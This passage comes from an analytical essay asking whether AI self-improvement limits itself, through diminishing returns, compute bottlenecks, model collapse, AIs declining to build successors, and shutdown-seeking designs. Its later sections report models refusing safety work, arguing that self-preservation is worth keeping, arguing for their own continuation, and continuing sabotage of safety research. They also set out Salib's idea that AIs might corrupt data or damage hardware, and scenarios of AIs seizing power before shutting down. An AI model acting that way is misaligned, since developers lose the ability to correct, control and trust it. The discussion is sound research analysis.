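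Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Fermi knew all this beforehand, and that nobody understands AI development nearly as well. They also answer the objection that every runaway process must meet a limit: "Just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low." Fermi's pile supports their answer. It ran at such low power that its own heat barely slowed it, and an outside trip, in the form of a control rod, ended the reaction.

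AI development also has a delay, between finding an improvement and having a new model that can use it for research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay's effect with a reproduction number, R. R compares how much a gain in capability raises research productivity with how much harder the gain makes further research. The effect of a gain grows with each development cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. However much effort goes into the research, the effect can multiply by at most R in each cycle. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most double every six months.

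Physics fixes the delay of a reactor's delayed neutrons, but AI developers can shorten their development cycle. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month training run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger system.

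### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns, asking how much intelligence an AI gets back when it puts its intelligence into improving itself. His paper sets out cases for low, middling and high returns.

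The argument for low returns is that most interesting computing tasks need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so w units of work yield a gain of only log(w). An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units, and adding those to its next round of work raises the gain only to 6.915. If returns are this low, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

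Middling returns would produce growth like that of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential for decades. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, no single AI would matter much beside billions of people, and growth would speed up gradually until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. The argument for high returns starts from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long for each new step in intelligence. People also developed agriculture, science and computing without being able to redesign their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms.

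The philosopher David Chalmers identified the crux as a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If instead each generation's improvement were half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers doubted that returns would fall like this, since small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing comparable. But Turing was working on a problem that few people had tried, so his example doesn't show whether returns diminish after people of his ability have already worked on a field.

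David Thorstad, who also disputes the shutdown arguments, makes this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find and that a single component that fails to improve can hold back everything else. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among those who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion.

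The chess example is weaker than it looks, because whether returns seem to diminish depends on the scale. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A useful model of growth needs a measure of capability that relates directly to how much research an AI can do.

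### The growth model

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Software capability doubles when the same computers can do twice as much intellectual work, either because each system runs on half the computing power or because it does better work. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If S is software capability and I is all the research done so far, then

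S ∝ I^r

To double S, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling of S also doubles the AI workforce, which halves the time needed for a given amount of research. Therefore

next doubling time = 2^(1/r − 1) × last doubling time

The table shows three values of r, supposing that the first doubling takes six months.

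| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings (months) | Capability after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | No finite value |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1,024 times the start |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 11 times the start |

With an r of 2, the doublings become so short that the formula gives infinite capability after about 20 months. This cannot happen, because r must fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware. Forethought points out that r would be zero at those limits, but sees no reason to expect them to be just above human ability.

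An r below 1 is negative feedback on growth, since each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, but it does not stop growth. With an r of 0.5, capability rises in a straight line for as long as the research continues. Growth can also be fast when the slowdown begins. In one of Forethought's examples, AI can already do all AI research, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times more capable in under a year.

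A nuclear chain reaction dies away when k is below 1, but past research findings remain. In Burtsev's simulations, rising difficulty eventually ends the period of amplification, but the system keeps the capability it gained. Even when feedback is never strong enough to amplify itself, human-level AI arrives 2.7 years sooner, in just over 21 years instead of an assumed 24. Burtsev chose the inputs to show how the model behaves, so the results are not forecasts.

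Diminishing returns meet some of the conditions for a negative coefficient, because they arise from the research itself and work whether or not anyone thinks the situation is dangerous. However, they act over months or years, which is far too slow to restrain an agent that is doing damage now. They are also less permanent than the feedback from uranium-238 in a reactor. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture or training method can make easy improvements available again and push R back above 1.

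### Estimates of r

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite this work as evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

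This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, though some people take it to. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That implies an r of about 5, and Forethought reports similar figures of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors. Ideas became much harder to find, yet each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of output. There was no explosion in the chip industry because chips did not design new chips, and companies had to hire more people instead.

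For software, Forethought relies mainly on studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers in each field grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r | If AI did the research, each doubling would take |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
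| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

The range for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these, is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4 because the studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, each of which could double r. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stays fixed, because the historical gains all came while researchers had a growing supply of computers for experiments.

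The data do not show whether the true value is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, with very wide uncertainty. They warn that research input and output are both poorly measured. For example, counting researchers misses changes in their ability or in the computing power each one has.

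Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as a research input and estimate r at almost exactly 1, because training efficiency roughly tripled each year, as did both research staff and the computing power available for experiments. This estimate may already be too high. The efficiency figure dates from 2024, and labs have since added their own AI agents as a research input on a large scale. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, r is below 1.

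### When computing power or people run short

The simple model assumes that research needs only intellectual labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so the outcome depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a lab with many researchers can manage with fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute.

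Suppose a lab starts with one unit of labour and one of computing power, equally important, and produces one unit of research. AI then multiplies its labour by 1,000 while its computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises to about 266 units. If σ is 0.5, it rises to just under 2 units, and more labour cannot raise it above 2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so Whitfill and Wu could look at how far the labs shifted from staff to computing power. Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But experiments have to keep pace with the size of the leading models, which have grown enormously. Counting near-frontier experiments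 instead of raw computing power gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour without extra experiments would produce no progress.

If the first result holds, a software explosion is still possible under roughly the same condition as before, that r is above 1. If the second holds, progress could accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier even with no growth in research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

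They do not say which model is right. The basic model has better data, but its result changed when they took the size of the leading AI models into account, and it should not have. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. The exact fraction does not affect the estimates, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

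Forethought gives reasons to think labs could work around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much. With plentiful AI labour, labs could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop unpromising experiments early. These workarounds would ease the bottleneck, but nobody has shown by how much.

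People are the other possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a cap on research capacity when AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, even if computing power is unlimited:

cap = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily some research tasks can substitute for others. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows at most 4 times the capacity of the people alone. Automating 90% raises the cap to 100 times, and 99% to 10,000 times. The limit matters while people still do a substantial share of the work, but it weakens rapidly as AI takes over the rest, so it is a poor counterpart to Doppler broadening, which takes effect as the fuel gets hotter.

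Human review of Claude's code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic still thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because its measurements show no flattening. This is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it slows.

Computing power also grows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower than the software one, but it helps ease the bottleneck.

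Public opposition can slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance. Forethought imagines people tightening the rules whenever progress seems too fast and relaxing them when it seems too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. That could hold growth steady, but it is an external control rather than self-limiting feedback, because it depends on people noticing the danger and agreeing to act.

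### Model collapse

Training may also create negative feedback. Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, and AI now writes much of that text. If learning from AI output makes models worse, the training data for later models will get worse as AI writes more of it.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model learns from a finite sample, in which some rare things appear too seldom or not at all. The text it produces contains even fewer of them. A second model trained only on that text cannot recover what is missing and loses more. Imperfections in each model's design and training add errors, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

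The simplest case uses numbers instead of language. A program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them by the standard maximum-likelihood method, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats. Each round shrinks the expected variance, a measure of spread, by 1%. After 100 rounds about 37% is left, and in the long run the variance falls to zero, so that every number is the same.

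Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar decline in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original articles in each round of training.

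Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the same remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared what happens when each generation's new data replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. For linear regression, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, but if the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models and other generative models showed the same pattern.

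Real developers are closer to the second case, because they keep the existing human text when a new model comes out. They can also discard bad output before training on the rest. If a model writes 100 programs and a developer keeps the 12 that pass their tests, the test results add information that the model lacked. A competent developer can therefore prevent model collapse, and has strong commercial reasons to do so. The risk may even shrink as models become more capable, because better models reproduce rare patterns more faithfully.

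### Measurements from 2026

The r model assumes that AI does all the research, which was not yet true in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback has to be for growth to sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In their data, a 1% improvement in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If r is 1, growth sustains its own acceleration once each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%.

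They then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That works out to a 9% gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same period to reach the threshold. But 9% is an average, and they believe the gain per point has been increasing, so the latest points may have added considerably more than the early ones.

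AI's role in AI research grew quickly during 2026. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

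The results behind OpenAI's average differ widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running models, and that OpenAI still describes people as central to the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to produce growth spurts. Suppose two parts of a system each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part comes to need no computing power, the system becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on improving the other part.

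METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the pace most directly, in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of test scores, and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are give a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in training computing could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

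If that is right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this five months ahead of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI research runs away in 2027. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect 2027 to bring an AI researcher that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Previously, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029.

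In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

These measurements are strong evidence that diminishing returns are not slowing AI development now. It is less certain whether the acceleration compounds. A company that adopts a useful tool may speed up once and then continue at the new pace, with r still below 1. Burtsev similarly points out that growth can be fast while R is below 1, and that the change may be too gradual to notice when R first rises above 1. A study of one company can also miss part of the feedback loop. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.8 internally, and each also gains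 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Neither would amplify its own gains in isolation, but together they have an R of 1.1.

The next year of data should help distinguish these possibilities. If AI has given Anthropic a one-time boost, its models should keep gaining about 29 points a year, or fewer once agents have automated the tasks they are suited to. If the gains compound, the number of points gained each year should keep rising even if computing power grows no faster.

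## Would an AI decline to build a stronger successor?

AI could also slow its own growth by declining to do the research that would make AI more capable. Many people fear that an AI more capable than they are would have different goals and escape their control. An AI that could build a more capable AI would face the same danger. If it acted to protect its goals, it might refuse, and the more capable it was, the more clearly it might see the danger and the more often it might refuse. That would be negative feedback on growth, and unlike diminishing returns, it could take effect immediately.

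### Gans's model

The economist Gans (2017) gave an early formal version of this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The model is set in a "jungle" economy, where each agent can take everything from anyone less powerful. Gans adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were more powerful than every person and could always use more material, it would take everything. But it starts with no power, so it has to acquire some.

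Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in accumulating power. An AI that makes paperclips would then face a power-seeker with a different goal, a use for its resources and the strength to take them. People face the same problem when they switch on the paperclip AI. If the paperclip AI has metal for 100 paperclips, it makes 100 with the power-seeker off and none with it on, because the power-seeker takes the metal. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the power-seeker off.

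The paperclip AI could try giving the power-seeker the goal of handing over everything it acquires. Gans argues that this would fail because the power-seeker could never be certain that its job was finished. It would keep gathering power in case it needed more, consuming resources that the paperclip AI could otherwise use.

The law professor Peter Salib later generalised the argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He describes Gans's model as resting on two strong assumptions. The first is that AI improves only by creating specialised power-seekers, and the second is that it cannot solve alignment, which here means making another AI pursue its goals. Gans accepts that the result depends on the first. If a single AI can improve itself and stay committed to its original goal, nothing in the model restrains it.

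Even with both assumptions, the model has no feedback that limits growth in research ability. The paperclip AI switches on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take its metal. In practice, research ability and the ability to take power overlap, since an AI that gets better at writing software also gets better at breaking into computers. If better research ability also means more power, the paperclip AI has a reason not to switch on research AIs either, which is closer to Salib's argument.

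### Why a successor might have different goals

Salib first argues that an AI has reason to fear a more capable successor, including an improved version of itself. To be safe, it would have to ensure that the successor shared its goals. Salib argues that this would be about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.

An AI seems to have one advantage in building a successor, since it could copy the scoring rule that its developers used to train it. But if the rule credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor becomes a rival for the same metal. A rule that credits every paperclip, whoever makes it, removes the rivalry, so a simple goal of that kind may be easy to pass on.

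Salib answers that an AI may not have learned the goal set by its scoring rule. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, in a training world that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, where it collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, an error that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A successor trained on the same rule might learn yet another goal. To pass on its actual goal, the AI would need to find it among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no known method could do that when Salib wrote.

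The difficulty may be smaller in practice. A commenter on the forum essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* notes that an AI can start from the method that produced it. A second training run by a similar method would probably produce similar goals.

Some improvements require no new training. Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper suggested that an AI could run on faster chips, or start many copies of itself and delete each one after its task, before its goals could drift. Salib replied that these changes are less likely to transform what an AI can do, and that a large increase in speed might still alter its behaviour. The first point looks weaker now that labs add a lot of research labour by running more coding agents, without changing any model's goals.

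Doubt about a successor's goals is also not enough to make an AI decline, because the successor might be worth the gamble. Suppose the AI achieves 1 unit of its goal by carrying on as it is. A successor would achieve G units if it shared the goal, which has probability p, and none if it did not. Building the successor is then worthwhile when

p × G > 1

If the successor would be twice as effective (G = 2), the AI builds it only if p is above 50%. If it would be ten times as effective, p only has to be above 10%. An AI therefore declines only if it is bad at alignment relative to how much more effective the successor would be.

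### The order in which three abilities emerge

The second step of Salib's argument concerns the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. The AI holds back only if it can already improve itself and see the risk, but cannot yet align a successor. The table applies this condition to the six possible orders.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does once it can improve itself | Feedback on growth |
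|---|---|---|
| 1. Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then waits until it can align a successor | None, then negative, then none |
| 2. Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | None |
| 3. Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Negative, then none |
| 4. Risk, alignment, improvement | Improves at once | None |
| 5. Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves at once | None |
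| 6. Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves at once | None |

Salib rates order 4 as low danger and order 5 as high danger, because in order 4 the AI understands from the start that it must solve alignment first. But in both orders the AI can align a successor by the time it can build one, so it never declines an improvement it could have made.

In order 3, which Salib considers by far the most likely, AI systems become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve AI, and finally to align it. Recognizing the risk requires only understanding that a more capable system could have conflicting goals. Improving AI also requires expertise in machine learning. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable one with the right goals. The evidence in 2024 fit this order. Most people could follow the argument for AI risk, few could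 advance AI research, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine learning research.

The ranking is plausible, but it implies that the restraint is temporary. In order 3, an AI gains a reason to wait as it becomes more capable, then loses that reason as its capability grows further. A reactor with a fuel coefficient like this would be stable when warm but unprotected when very hot. Salib hopes people would use the pause to solve alignment themselves. They could then align the existing AIs, which would build successors that shared human aims.

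To have this restraint, an AI also has to care what happens to its goals. If it aims only to finish its current research task, it loses nothing when a later model has different values, so it lacks the restraint in all six orders. The restraint requires goals that extend well beyond that task, and such goals also give an agent more reason to resist shutdown.

### Races between AIs

People who fear advanced AI still build it, partly because they expect their rivals to do so anyway. The third step in Salib's argument is that AIs might avoid this problem. They might be able to prove their intentions by showing each other their code, or predict each other because they are copies. The first AIs capable of the research would also be few, which makes agreement easier.

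Until they reach an agreement, the race weakens their restraint. Let q be the chance that, if the AI declines, someone else builds a successor that leaves it with nothing. Declining is now worth only 1 − q, so if the AI's own successor would arrive first, building is worthwhile when

p × G > 1 − q

With G at 2 and q at 90%, the AI would build even with just over a 5% chance of getting the successor's goals right. A participant in the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that selection for productive research would favour AIs that believe their alignment methods work. Another replies that more capable AIs would settle whether the danger is real, whereas human ability stays the same. If the danger is real, this reply gives the best reason to expect negative feedback, but unlike Doppler broadening, that feedback would depend on the AI judging correctly.

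Salib also suggests that AIs might stop people from building stronger models by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. This would be negative feedback on the growth of capability, but it would come with positive feedback on action, because the AIs would be slowing that growth by deceiving their developers and defying their instructions.

### The predicted plateau

Salib predicted that when AIs reached roughly human-level ability, progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". There was no sign of this by late 2026, when METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, but even a much smaller acceleration than METR found would not be a plateau.

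If Salib's argument is right, some reluctance should already be visible. The argument requires only that an AI can see the risk and do the research, and models could explain the risk in 2024 and now do much of the research. One defence of the prediction is that the models of 2026 are still too uneven to count as human-level, which Salib defines as able to do every cognitive task as well as an average person, but the argument does not depend on that definition.

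The other defence is that AIs have not been allowed to decide. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. The companies assign this work whatever their models might prefer, and if a model refuses, its developer can retrain it until it agrees. This defence preserves the prediction, but it also means that the restraint works only if the developers it is supposed to restrain allow it.

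### Have models refused?

There is little evidence that models object to building more capable successors. In the most relevant experiment, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers asked them to help monitor or change an AI model, which in some versions was the assistant itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused. They sometimes objected that an AI should not take part in its own training, or that such work needed human approval. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often. Whether the model under study was the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference, although an assistant might expect the other model to replace it too.

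The purpose of the research mattered more. The two models refused safety-related work, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, much more often than general work, such as improving its mathematics. They sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping. This gives some support to Salib's idea that an AI will defend its values. But limiting capability would require the opposite pattern, because the models were more willing to make a successor more capable than to make it easier to control.

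The refusals were also fragile. When models working alone tried to end a task without doing it, the test sent automatic notices asking them to continue, and some models complied after two or three. In a real case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help edit transcripts so that models being evaluated would report that they were in ordinary use. It agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, though the Opus 4.5 preview still refused.

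UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that refusals had nearly disappeared by the next round of tests. Across 297 scenarios, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never declined to help with safety research. The institute considers this an improvement, as would, presumably, a company that wants the work done. All the models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may behave differently outside a test.

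In the same tests, no model began sabotaging research unprompted. When the researchers gave models a task in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The later Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research in the institute's testing, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sabotage of this kind could make a successor less safe, but it would not delay one.

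In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. This is close to the motive Salib describes, but Opus 4 was facing removal and had not been asked to build its replacement. Anthropic treats the behaviour as a safety risk and addresses it partly through training.

Anthropic has also interviewed its models about their circumstances. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, lists "Lack of input on successors" among the topics that Claude models rated most negatively. Mythos Preview said it would like a say in how Anthropic develops its successors but did not want a veto.

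The firmest limits on AI's role in building AI have come from Anthropic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company made Claude less effective, in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at helping users develop frontier language models. Anthropic's stated aim is to avoid speeding up competitors who break its terms of service. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company also urged the whole industry to prepare to slow down together in case models start to create their own successors. Both measures are like an external reactor trip, because they depend on a company's decision and would work the same way if Claude had no preference about its successors.

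## Could an AI be given a goal that makes greater ability end in stopping?

An AI that declines to build a successor may still have good reason to keep itself running. A few researchers have proposed giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, while its developers make this so difficult that only an AI with a dangerous level of ability could do it. A weaker AI would do its job, while one strong enough to be dangerous would switch itself off. This is the closest designed counterpart to a negative coefficient, because ability itself triggers the shutdown. The reasoning is consistent with Thornley's first theorem, under which an agent that prefers shutdown tries to bring it about.

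### Death as zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines how an ideal agent would treat its own death. The agent is AIXI, a mathematical model that can learn any environment a computer could simulate and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what very capable agents might do.

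AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 60% to one observation and 30% to another, leaving 10% unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though nobody specified that reward.

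Whether the agent would end itself therefore depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose it has three steps left and can end itself before or after any of them. Its work in those steps would earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, on a range from 0 to 1. The developer then subtracts 1 from every reward, so the range becomes −1 to 0.

| When the agent ends itself | Total reward, scale from 0 to 1 | Total reward, scale from −1 to 0 |
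|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0 | 0 |
| After the first step | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| After the second step | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Never (it completes all three) | 2.1 | −0.9 |

The agent does best by completing all three steps on the first scale and by ending itself at once on the second. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death if rewards are never negative, and takes such an action as soon as it can if they are always negative. In most reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan loses the same amount, but here a plan that ends early loses less.

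An agent that has no way to end itself must go through all three steps whatever it does. It ranks its ways of working as before, so it does its job normally. Now suppose the agent can try to end itself before the first step, but trying loses it 0.2 in reward. If such attempts succeed 10% of the time, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is less than the loss. If they succeed 90% of the time, the expected gain is 0.81, so the agent tries. Greater ability therefore leads the agent to stop, which makes the feedback negative.

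Martin and colleagues suggest that such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike earlier tripwire proposals, this one does not rely on an explicit rule that a clever agent might find a way around. They call the idea tentative and warn that an agent that seeks its own destruction would itself be a hazard, so designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

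They also prove that each time an agent learning about its environment survives a risk, it becomes surer that there was no risk, because it can never observe its own death. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying from the course of action it has followed falls to zero, whatever the true chance. An ordinary agent could therefore grow bolder.

For an agent that wants to stop, the same reasoning lowers its confidence in methods that have failed. Suppose it starts out thinking that a method is equally likely to work half the time or not at all. After three failures, it would see only an 11% chance that the method works half the time. It would probably abandon the method and go back to work, although methods it had never tried would look as promising as before. This suits the people who want the work done, but it could delay the stop if the agent later became able to make an abandoned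 method work.

### A final goal of being shut down

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) turned the idea into a design proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and a barrier keeps it from shutting itself down until it develops a dangerous ability. If developers fear that it will learn to hack, they put the shutdown control behind security that only a skilled hacker could defeat. They also promise to shut the AI down once it has done enough work. The AI then works towards the promised shutdown unless it learns to hack, in which case it breaks through the security and shuts itself down.

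Many researchers try to give AI goals that match human goals, which are hard to define and achieve. Goldstein and Robinson call their approach "beneficial goal misalignment", because the AI's goal, shutting itself down, is of no use to people but is easy to define and, without the barrier, easy to reach. Developers could define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and train the AI to pursue it by giving a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal would suit an AI that manages a business and one that writes software.

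Another advantage of giving an AI the goal of shutting down is that once it succeeds, it can't keep working to make its success more certain. Goldstein and Robinson call that behavior entrenchment. Suppose an AI wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it might be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but it could still raise that figure a little by counting them again or making more. If nothing else matters to it, it will carry on, and it may eventually compete with people for resources. An AI whose goal is to shut down also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because it has to be running to believe anything.

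This argument covers only the time after the AI tries to shut itself down. Before trying, the AI might have reason to take power from people, because a failed attempt could lead them to block every later one. Goldstein and Robinson reply that taking power first would be less reliable, since people might defeat a bid for power, while a direct attempt at shutdown would probably succeed. People who noticed the bid could also let the AI shut down.

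The reply is weaker if the AI cares about staying off, because it would then have a reason to stop people from restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has other work to return to. Developers would therefore have to specify how long shutdown lasts, and both permanent and temporary shutdown give the AI some reason to act against people before it stops.

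### Conitzer's safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose primary goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't. A weak inner barrier separates the AI from the shutdown control, and a much stronger outer barrier separates it from the rest of the world. Developers make the inner barrier only just strong enough that they would start to worry about any AI that could get past it. An AI that reached that level of ability would shut itself down, much as a boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure reaches a set level.

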